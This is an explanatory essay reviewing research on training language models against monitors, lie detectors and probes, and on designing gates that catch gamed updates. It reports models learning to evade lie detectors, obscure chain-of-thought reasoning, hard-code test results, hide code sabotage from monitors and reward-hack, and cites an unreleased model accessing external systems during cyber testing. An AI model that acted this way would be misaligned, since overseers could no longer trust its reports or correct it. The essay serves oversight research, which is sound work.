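Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", in a passage quoted by the 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* Both effects improve the detector's score, so the score can't show how much of each has happened.

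In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) proposes a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. Training on a tool may fix a fault that developers can already see, but it makes them less able to find the faults they can't see. He expects them to lose that ability where they need it most. The rule's obvious drawback is that it forbids training on some of the most specific evidence about what a model is doing wrong.

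Bronson Schoen, commenting on a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, argues that developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its internal activations. But if they train on its activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

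The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes sees a dilemma in training a model that keeps learning against a fixed judge. If the training is powerful, the model will learn to exploit the judge, but if it is weak, it will eventually fail to pull back a model that has drifted far from its original character. A drift limit makes exploitation less likely but does not solve the second problem.

John Wentworth takes the objection furthest. He opposes training even on human judgements of outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and so makes the remaining problems harder to find. This position is consistent, but it rules out most of the methods developers currently use to align models.

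### The case for studying it

Nanda replies that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason why outputs should be acceptable proxies and internal activations forbidden ones. Experiments have to determine which proxies still track good behaviour after a model is trained on them. Activations could also help with goals that are hard to define by behaviour alone, such as doing something for the right reasons or behaving well when nobody is watching.

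Nanda also disputes that training on one internal signal would make all the others unreliable. Interpretability covers many techniques. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations, and more complex probes may still work after training has made linear ones unreliable. He thinks other researchers could easily test whether a given technique causes concealment. He accepts a stronger case for protecting the chain of thought, because it is easy to read and has already proved useful.

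*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further and tentatively recommends training on some proxies while keeping others for evaluation. It argues that developers made current models mostly helpful and honest by training on proxies such as an AI judge's ratings. It accepts that a monitor becomes a poor test once developers have trained on it, but evading several varied monitors at once may be harder to learn than behaving well. Developers can also fix the task that allowed the misbehaviour, or train the model to follow a general principle against it, instead of penalising whatever a monitor flags.

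Both sides agree that training on a monitor can produce real improvement or concealment, but they disagree about which is more likely and whether developers could tell the difference. The success of current models does not settle this, because developers judge alignment partly with tests that resemble the training proxies, and the most worrying failures would be the ones those tests miss. Small experiments can at least show what makes improvement or concealment more likely.

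### Detector accuracy

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training with a lie detector makes models honest or teaches them to evade it. Its dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one prompt, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The prompt includes a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident.

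The detector was a simple probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it only to label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. These values represent human judges who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it.

They turned these values into preferences between answers and used two methods to train models on them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from their relative scores under a reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the stored pairs of answers, without generating its own. The table shows one model from each of three settings.

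| Method | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased sharply to over 85% of answers when the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%. An average lie should not have been worth telling at those rates. If the detector catches a lie with probability p, its average value is

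2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever p is above one-third. At a detection rate of 70%, an average lie is worth −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have learned to tell lies that the detector caught much less often than average. The detector read the original model's activations and not those of the model in training, so they could evade it only through their choice of words.

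DPO models had less opportunity to find such lies because they did not try out new responses during training. They lied about as often as the labels favoured lying. Cundy and Gleave state that labellers prefer a detected lie to the truth 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels would favour lying 17% of the time using the first figure and 23% using the second. The model lied 15% of the time.

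A very accurate detector did make GRPO models honest, but probably because the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn that they were worth more than the truth. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only about 3,000 undetected ones remained in the training data, compared with about 18,000 at 70%. A stronger reward model, with access to the true values, generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so the detection rate needed for honesty may rise as models improve.

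Catching more lies also means more false alarms. At the threshold that caught 68% of lies, the detector wrongly flagged about 10 in 10,000 truthful answers. Catching 91% meant wrongly flagging about 100 in 10,000.

The detector was still useful despite the evasion. Many of the successful lies scored much higher on it than truthful answers did, but below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave tested only one dataset and imitated human judges with a fixed rule, so the 70% figure is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

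### Limits on drift

The KL penalty mattered as much as the detector in some of these runs. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO models with a weak penalty told undetected lies about 90% of the time. Lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. The penalty made much less difference at a detection rate of 91%, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

A standard formula explains how a modest change in the penalty can have such a large effect. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the constant in the over-optimisation curves. Suppose a model originally tells the truth 99.9% of the time and an undetectable lie 0.1% of the time. If the lie earns 1 point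 more than the truth, its odds rise by a factor of e^(1/β).

| Penalty strength β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% |

Halving β squares the factor, so a small cut in the penalty can turn an honest model into one that nearly always lies. The β values in the table can't be compared with those in the experiment, because GRPO rescaled the rewards there.

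Gao and colleagues found less benefit from KL penalties. In their experiments, a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not improve the score a model achieved at a given KL distance from the starting model. The results are compatible because a penalty helps when the starting model is honest and would have to change a lot before producing dishonest outputs that score well, but it can't add a property that the starting model lacks.

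*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, according to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* Models learned to cheat on coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test results while a deception probe contributed to the reward. Some learned to evade the probe, but combining a strong enough KL penalty with a large enough penalty for detected deception produced honest models. Both penalties restrict what else the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest reasoning models, whose developers use increasingly weak ones.

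### Frozen and refitted probes

A monitor can also become inaccurate because training changes the model it reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared fixed probes with probes updated after every training step. The researchers used probe scores as the only alignment signal and added a KL penalty on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. For harmfulness, they started with a Mistral model that had little safety training and a Llama model whose refusals they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

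The fixed probes' loss fell to zero, but the models still helped with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a benchmark of harmful assistance. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together across the probe's boundary.

In a simplified version, the probe flags any activation with a score above 0, and the loss for each answer is max(0, 1 + score). Harmful answers have a score of 1.5 and harmless ones −1.5. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful answers score −1.5 and harmless ones −4.5. The loss for harmful answers falls from 2.5 to 0, but the two groups are as far apart as before. A new probe with its boundary at −3 would separate them perfectly.

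Refitting the probes prevented the model from escaping this way. Harmful assistance fell substantially, while general performance stayed close to its original level. Honesty also rose on 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict beliefs it otherwise states, from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with the best set of probes. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts, which probably inflated these figures, but the gains seem too large for that to explain them entirely.

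Nanda had worried that regular refitting would leave a model without representations that any simple probe could read. The researchers tested this by fitting new linear probes to the trained models. The table shows the probability that a new probe scores a random harmful or dishonest example higher than a random benign or honest one, where 0.5 is chance. In the last column, training used a set of 16 non-linear probes.

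| Model and property | Before training | After training on one linear probe | After training on 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These results are good evidence that probe training does not necessarily erase the information that later probes need. On other data, the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.91. But some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted probes from scratch at every step instead of updating them. Because of this, and because the runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, Nanda's worry may still apply to longer or stronger training.

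However, the new probes were mostly applied to stored examples rather than to the trained model's own misbehaviour. A model might represent dishonesty more clearly when it reads someone else's lie than when it tells its own. The probes were also much worse on the honesty prompts on which the model had improved, scoring 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

Even successful probe training had odd side effects, because the probe penalises bad internal states without specifying a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Others produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. The models trained for honesty remained coherent and challenged false premises. A gate that checked only for harmful content would accept all these changes.

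The over-optimisation formula also predicts a benefit from refitting. Gao and colleagues estimate that training a new reward model k times during a run, each time on fresh judgements, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. With β = 0.5 and a total distance of d = 2, four rounds would add about 1.4 points. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up. The estimate also leaves α unchanged, so refitting would correct errors that appear as the model moves towards outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, but not ordinary noise in the proxy.

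### Conflict between reward and monitor

As with a gate's limit, the pressure on a monitor in training depends on what the model can gain by getting past it. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a similar idea for chains of thought in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026). They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning text, and classify the relation between them before training begins:

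- Aligned: improving the reasoning text by its own measure also helps the output. They predict that training will make the reasoning easier to monitor.
- Orthogonal: neither part affects the other, and they predict no change.
- In conflict: the reasoning that earns the best output is the reasoning that the other part penalises. They predict that monitoring will become harder.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* summarises experiments that tested the framework by training language models in several environments. Conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor, and were also difficult to optimise. In one example, a model has to keep track of a series of coin flips. The output reward requires it to write down intermediate results, while a length penalty discourages writing. The model responds with abbreviations that readers can no longer interpret with confidence.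 A monitor can therefore lose information even when the model has no reason to deceive anyone.

A simple calculation shows why a larger penalty doesn't remove a conflict. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests and loses 0.5 points when a monitor flags its reasoning. The model can solve 40% of the tasks properly, and it knows an exploit that always passes the tests.

| Behaviour | Average reward, penalty of 0.5 | Average reward, penalty of 2 | Average reward, penalty of 2, with repaired tests |
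|---|---|---|---|
| Proper work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exploit that the monitor detects | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Exploit that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The larger penalty makes proper work better than a detected exploit, but an undetected exploit is still the best option. Repairing the tests so that exploits fail removes the reward for evasion. The lie-detector experiment had a similar conflict, because judges preferred an undetected lie to the truth. In the linear model of drift, this conflict means that gain and damage point in similar directions.

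Before Kaufmann and colleagues' work, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can hide misbehaviour from the monitor without stopping it. It suggested that developers may have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning informative. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough, since *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less informative.

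Combining monitors may help even when the conflict is severe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. When researchers trained it against either a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, it learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor. When they trained it against both, it could not use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. The reward explicitly favoured sabotage, so this was a harder test than ordinary training. But Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a more capable model might manage what it could not.

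## Design choices that make a monitor harder to game

Once developers train against a monitor, they need a different one to tell whether the model has improved or only learned to pass the first one. Several other design choices make gaming harder, but each requires more data or compute, or rejects some useful updates.

### Separate monitors for training, gating and auditing

A developer can divide the available tests into three sets. Scores on the first set go into the training loss or reward, the monitor uses the second to accept or reject updates, and an audit uses the third once, on the finished model. Training then can't directly exploit quirks in the monitor's tests, and submitting updates repeatedly until the monitor accepts one can't exploit quirks in the audit's tests.

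*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a loop for improving robot policies. The loop adopts a new policy outright if its measured gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error, and runs a confirmation test if the gain is smaller. An optional acceptance evaluation stays locked until the run ends.

The main drawback is that each purpose gets less data. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous prompts in a random sample, its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. With only 1,000 prompts for each purpose, that limit rises to 0.3%. If developers change the training because of an audit's result, that audit is no longer independent. Rerunning it would turn it into a gate, so they need a new audit.

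Separate data don't help if every evaluator has the same fault. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, fitted a linear model of the displacement an action causes, using only small actions, but the true effect levelled off for larger ones. An adaptive search then tried 256 actions and kept the one with the highest predicted success. On new targets, predicted success exceeded true success by 40.8 percentage points when the search had reused the same targets, and by 41.9 points when it had drawn fresh targets for every attempt. When the linear model was correct, both gaps were below half a point. An audit should therefore differ from the gate in method as well as in data, and should measure real outcomes where possible.

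Separation also fails if the proposer can change the gate. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that scores verified correctness instead of the model's own confidence, with acceptance criteria that the improving system cannot edit. With this gate, a small model's held-out accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. A check of all 72 possible input combinations confirmed that the gate followed its rules, but it can't establish that the tests measure the right thing.

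*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if candidates can depend on the gate's decision, no gate that always returns an answer, even one that nobody can edit, can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate can still avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting some good ones.

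### How much the gate reveals

A monitor is harder to game if it tells the proposer only whether a candidate passed. A score reveals more, and a written explanation can reveal far more than a score. With 1,000 anchors and 20 submissions, the counting bound for adaptive testing limits the monitor's error to 0.09 if each answer is pass or fail, and to 0.26 if each answer is a score with 1,000 possible values.

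*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a coding model by storing short written instructions, without changing its weights. The system logs rejected instructions but never includes them in later prompts, so it reveals very little to the model about past rejections. The drawback is that the model may propose the same bad instruction again.

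*HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses more detailed feedback to improve the software around a model. A separate AI agent checks each update for leaked data and for too many examples in the prompt. If the agent rejects an update, it gives a written reason, and the proposer can revise the update a fixed number of times before the system abandons it. The system then runs a separate performance test on updates that pass.

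Telling a proposer why an update was rejected seems a sensible compromise. An explanation such as "this prompt contains test answers" can help the proposer fix a real fault and reveals little about the performance data. But the proposer could also use it to disguise the answers better, which is a good reason to limit the number of revisions.

### Rotated tests

An operator can replace the test questions regularly, so that what a proposer learns about one set helps it less on the next. Drawing the questions from a fixed pool only delays the problem. If each test uses a random 500 questions from a pool of 10,000 and the proposer sees them, it will have seen about 40% of the pool after ten tests and about 90% after 45. The gate in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* blocks any change that has passed only old tests, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

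*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) tested a more active form of rotation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and an effect on the model's alignment score. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. In the simplest version, about 10% of random beliefs are deceptive even when the correlation between score and value is 0.8.

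The dynamic test replaced weak or redundant questions with new ones about beliefs that were common among successful models, associated with bad outcomes, or poorly covered by the existing questions. The table compares its final results with those of a fixed test.

| Change to the simulation | Alignment score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 | – |
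| Evaluator that improves over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, plus random mutation of beliefs | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Dynamic testing alone made the models worse. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may have temporarily disrupted the population. Combining it with the other changes worked much better, but Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so dynamic testing may have contributed little. The simulation models an improving evaluator by gradually raising the correlation between score and value, so part of the benefit follows from the assumptions. Eicher also concludes that all three measures improved significantly, although the alignment score did not change significantly.

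The simulation is too abstract to predict how rotating questions would affect a real gate, but it illustrates how new questions could plausibly repeat the errors of the old ones if both are based on the same mistaken idea of alignment.

### Combining monitors

Suppose an update must pass three monitors, each of which passes 10% of bad updates. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of bad updates pass all three. If they all miss the same bad updates, 10% still pass, the same as with one monitor.

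A small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of using several monitors. Suppose three monitors each pass 10% of bad updates. If all three miss the same 2% and make independent errors on the rest, about 2.05% of bad updates pass all three, roughly 20 times as many as if their errors were fully independent. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would not reduce this below 2%.

Requiring every monitor to pass also blocks more good updates. Cheng and colleagues give a formula for when a gate does more good than harm on average. Let π be the share of proposals that are beneficial, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. If the gate accepts a share α of beneficial proposals and β of harmful ones, the average change is positive when

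παG > (1 − π)βL.

Suppose 60% of proposed updates are good, with an average gain of 1. Each monitor approves 90% of good updates and 10% of bad ones, and the monitors' errors are independent. The last two columns give the average change per proposed update for two sizes of loss.

| Gate | Good updates accepted | Bad updates accepted | Average change, loss of 4 | Average change, loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
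| None | 100% | 100% | −1.00 | −7.40 |
| One monitor | 90% | 10% | +0.38 | −0.26 |
| At least two of three must pass | 97.2% | 2.8% | +0.54 | +0.36 |
| All three must pass | 72.9% | 0.1% | +0.44 | +0.43 |

With three monitors, a majority vote is best when losses are moderate, and a unanimous vote is best when they are large. If all three monitors make the same errors, both rules give the same results as a single monitor.

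The formula also shows how much gaming a gate can tolerate. With one monitor and a loss of L = 4, the average change stays positive until the proposer has learned to get about 34% of bad updates accepted. But the average is a poor guide when a single bad update could be catastrophic, because L is then very large and hard to estimate.

Cheng and colleagues' gate combines tests that the coding model can see, private tests, and checks that a program's outputs relate to one another as they should. It accepts an update only if results improve on the private tests and don't decline substantially on the others. In one experiment with 12 rounds of updates, average performance was 0.775 with no updates and 0.713 when the model used each accepted instruction for every kind of task. With the same proposals and gate decisions, the average was 0.816 when the model used each accepted instruction only for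 the kind of task on which the gate had tested it.

The gate had therefore approved instructions that worked where it tested them and did harm elsewhere. Limiting where a change applies prevents this harm but also gives up any benefit to other tasks. Weight updates are harder to limit because they usually affect the whole model, although an operator could use a separate adapter for each kind of task.

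### Certified regions of weights

A gate that tests updates one at a time gives each of them a new chance to pass by mistake. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid this by certifying a region of weight space before any update arrives. Every model in the region meets a written specification, regardless of the data or training method that produced it. The method has five steps:

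1. The developer writes a specification, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task.
2. The algorithm gives each weight a range around its current value. Together, the ranges form a box in weight space.
3. It runs the network on these ranges instead of on single numbers, a technique called interval bound propagation. This gives a limit on the worst output that any model in the box could produce for each example.
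4. It widens the box while keeping the worst case within the specification, using a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two.
5. During later training, it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end of the range.

Suppose a model answers correctly when 2w₁ + w₂ is positive, and the box allows w₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from −0.6 to −0.4. The sum is between 1.2 and 1.8, so every model in the box answers correctly. If an update would raise w₁ to 1.3, the algorithm sets w₁ to 1.1 instead. When a model learns several tasks, the algorithm computes a box for each task and keeps the weights within the region where all the boxes overlap.

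For the specified property, this prevents two kinds of gaming. Making many attempts inside the box is no riskier than making one, and small updates cannot add up to a violation because their total must also stay inside the box.

The certificate still needs a correction for sampling error. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 91.2% on the sample. The correction is valid only if the sample was not used to choose the box.

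Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on sequences of image-classification tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was generally competitive with standard defences against forgetting, and it also gave guarantees. They then trained linear classifiers on embeddings from several companies' models to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. The certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, though accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower. In these tests, they updated only the small classifier and kept the underlying language models frozen.

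The box can also block learning. In one MNIST test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the algorithm used some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to move, but an operator may not have that data. The worst-case limits are looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

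The certificate covers only the developer's written specification. Suppose the specification requires a model to refuse 99% of requests from a certain distribution of dangerous prompts. An update inside the certified box could still make the model write insecure code or give bad medical advice, and training will find such an update if it improves the score. The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of dangerous prompts. Certification removes the monitor's errors in checking the specification, but the specification is still a proxy for what the operator wants.

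### What to do after a rejection

An operator whose gate has rejected an update can retry blindly, shrink the update or look for the cause.

A blind retry doesn't use information from the earlier failure, so the main risk is that it passes by chance. Ma and Wu require fresh test data and a new share of the error budget for every retry. Their gate can also defer its decision on an update when the evidence is too weak to accept or reject it.

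Shrinking a rejected update preserves some of the training gain but leaves the update's direction unchanged. It is suitable when the harm comes only from moving too far, as in trust region policy optimisation, but it is a poor response to an update that teaches the model something bad.

Developers can remove a fault only after diagnosing it. Anthropic's bumpers essay suggests reading training logs, running the evaluation on earlier checkpoints and repeating the failed audit in more detail. The remedy may be as simple as redesigning a reward or removing badly labelled data. Developers then rewind and retrain, unless the failure also gives them reason to doubt the audits.

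Diagnosis takes more work, and the fix may still address only what the monitor can detect. Developers can check for this with a monitor they did not use in the diagnosis.

Repeated failures should also lead to a different approach. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, a lack of improvement eventually forces a switch to another class of strategy. Rewinding also has limits, particularly in robotics. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring old software does not repair a damaged object.

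### Models that judge their own updates

A model can act as its own gate by judging whether an update would make it behave worse by its current standards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a gate of this kind for reinforcement learning. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) judges each new piece of experience, which consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. It decides as follows:

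1. Make two copies of the agent.
2. Train one copy on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new experience, for the same number of steps.
3. Estimate how well each resulting policy would perform, using the agent's current reward model and value function without any further changes.
4. Keep the new experience only if adding it does not lower the estimate.

In one test, an agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and its real task is to move the box up. A faulty cell gives 5 points of reward whenever the agent steps on it, but the agent gets the most reward from the cell by moving the box down. An ordinary agent learns to do this. MCVL forecasts that learning from the 5-point reward would lead to a policy that moves the box down. Its current estimator scores that policy poorly, so MCVL discards the experience.

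If the estimator is never wrong by more than ε, an accepted experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, because the estimate for one policy may be ε too high and the estimate for the other ε too low. This guarantee covers a single decision. Opryshko and colleagues don't prove a limit on the total decline over many decisions, so slow drift is still possible in principle.

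Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four simple grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, each with a reward that the agent could exploit. Ordinary agents exploited it, while MCVL reached about the same true performance as an agent trained directly on the true reward. In the grid worlds, they also examined a penalty on drift from a safe policy, of the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. For many of the agents, no penalty strength would have favoured the best policy over both the safe policy and the exploit.

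In further experiments, a version that looked only one training step ahead did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because by the time the policy changed, the estimator had already learned to assign the exploit a high value. Replacing bad experiences with large penalties worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties kept the forecasts from exploring the bad policies and so made the gate less reliable. A frozen reward model without the gate matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so the gate made a clear difference in only some of them.

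MCVL made training on the robot-control tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also needs initial data without reward hacking, and did no better than an ordinary agent when it had none. Most of the tests used the true simulator to forecast results, which a real system would not have. The method fails if the estimator already assigns a high value to the exploit. For example, if an agent in a boat-racing game learns early that collecting boosts is good, the gate would approve a policy of collecting boosts instead of finishing the race.

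The blog post *Consent-Based RL* proposes something similar for language models. An early checkpoint of the model, which the author assumes is already roughly aligned, reviews each record of attempted behaviour before it is used for training. Because the checkpoint never changes, its standards cannot drift. Later checkpoints can also act as judges, and a disagreement between them leads to human review and a search for what changed.

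An old checkpoint may lack concepts that the new model has learned. In the post's example, a driving model hits what looks to the old checkpoint like a box, but the new model knows a person is inside. The post's author expects the new model to recognise such an act as wrong even after training has reinforced it, which would reveal a disagreement. No experiment supports this prediction.

One commenter notes that the proposal is essentially ordinary reinforcement learning with an AI judge added to the reward. Another objects that using a judge to search over many updates is likely to result in updates that game the judge. A language model can sway a judge through subtle features of its text, whereas a delivery robot has few ways to influence one. As with other filters on training data, training would then reinforce whatever bad behaviour the judge consistently misses.

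One commenter suggests using the judge to help construct good updates instead of choosing among many candidates, but acknowledges that nobody has a practical way to do this. Consent-based training would also take a lot of compute, since a language model has to review every attempt. The best feature of consent-based training is probably the comparison between checkpoints, which can reveal a change that a single judge would miss.

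### Signs of gaming

Operators can check the monitor's records for a cluster of scores just below the threshold, which is one sign of gaming. If candidate updates are not adapting to the threshold, about as many should fall just above it as just below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.050 nats, and an operator counts 40 candidates between 0.045 and 0.050 and 12 between 0.050 and 0.055. If each candidate were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 40 or more of the 52 falling below the threshold would be less than 1 in 10,000.

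A count of update scores near the threshold must include rejected candidates, because accepted scores always stop at the threshold. It should also use the scores before any shrinking, since a gate that shrinks updates until they just pass creates a cluster there by itself. A cluster that the gate didn't create shows only that the proposer is responding to the limit, and the updates may still be harmless if the monitor is accurate.

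Coarse scores can also produce misleading patterns. *NIOCIS* (2026) describes a system that selects tools for AI agents and accepts an update if accuracy on roughly 380 test examples falls by no more than half a percentage point. The system rejected 13 of 40 updates, and six of the 27 it accepted had lost exactly one example. Those six losses are not evidence of gaming, because one example is the only decline the rule permits.

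A growing gap between the results of the gate's monitor and those of a held-out monitor is better evidence of gaming. In the following example, each monitor measures how often a model complies with dangerous requests, using 1,000 fresh prompts each time.

| Accepted updates | Gate's monitor | Held-out monitor | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
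| 150 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.1 |

The initial gap may exist only because the held-out prompts are harder. By the last row, the gap is about three times its standard error and the two monitors have moved in opposite directions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator who looked only at the gate's monitor would think the model was becoming safer.

If the held-out monitor had the same blind spot as the monitor that approves updates, no gap would appear between their results. The held-out monitor also gradually becomes less independent as the operator acts on its results, so the operator should check it rarely and keep another in reserve.

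Researchers can also test a monitor by submitting updates they know are bad. Anthropic's essay proposes that researchers who know every audit try to build misaligned models that pass. If any model passes, the audits need work. Failing to build one is weaker evidence that the audits work, because the researchers can try only a small share of the possible misaligned models.

### The cost of strictness

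A very strict gate can look safe only because it blocks nearly every update. Ma and Wu studied this with a simulated robot that learns to push objects of different mobility. It started with two tasks, then received eight more one at a time. To pass, an update had to raise the success rate on the new task by at least 5 percentage points and lower it by no more than 5 points on any earlier task, with an overall error budget of 5%.

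One study compared gates that applied the same requirements but used different statistical tests. The range-based gate used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin of error depends on the possible range of scores, not on how much the scores actually vary. The paired gate ran the old and new policies under the same conditions and counted how often one succeeded where the other failed.

The difference between the range-based and paired gates is largest when an update leaves an earlier skill unchanged, so both policies always get the same result. With three comparisons on the first attempt, the range-based gate needs 4,229 pairs of runs per comparison to rule out a 5-point decline, or 25,374 runs in total. The paired gate needs 117 pairs per comparison, or 702 runs in total, because 117 pairs without a disagreement are strong evidence that disagreements are rare. A third gate, based on the empirical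 Bernstein inequality, also adjusts to how much the results vary.

Each gate evaluated the same 256 updates, from 32 runs of eight updates each. The table shows how many updates each gate accepted with different numbers of test runs per update.

| Test runs allowed per update | Range-based gate | Empirical Bernstein gate | Paired gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 81 (31.6%) |
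| 20,000 | 0 | 195 (76.2%) | 229 (89.5%) |

None of the accepted updates violated the requirements, so the range-based gate gave no extra protection by blocking every update. An operator should look for a more efficient test before concluding that safety requires so many rejections.

Ma and Wu also let each gate's decisions affect later training, with 2,000 test runs per update.

| Method | Updates adopted | Final success | Forgetting (points) |
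|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no gate | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Replay of old examples, no gate | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With the paired gate, the robot adopted no qualifying candidate in 60.4% of the rounds where at least one met the requirements. Replay without a gate did far better, because replay already prevented forgetting and left little harm for a gate to stop. Improving how updates are made can therefore help more than improving the gate.

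These figures come from a very simple simulation with no vision or realistic contact between objects. Ma and Wu also included a candidate that left old skills exactly unchanged, which suits the paired gate. Updates to a large shared model would probably cause more disagreements and need more test runs.

An operator can estimate how many good updates a gate rejects by fully evaluating a sample of the rejected ones, as long as the results never reach the proposer. If many of them turn out to be good, the gate is too strict or its test is too weak. The operator then has reason to improve the test before loosening the limit.

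### Safety cases for training

A gate judges an update only after training has produced it, but a capable model can also do damage during training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions and further isolated its research systems.

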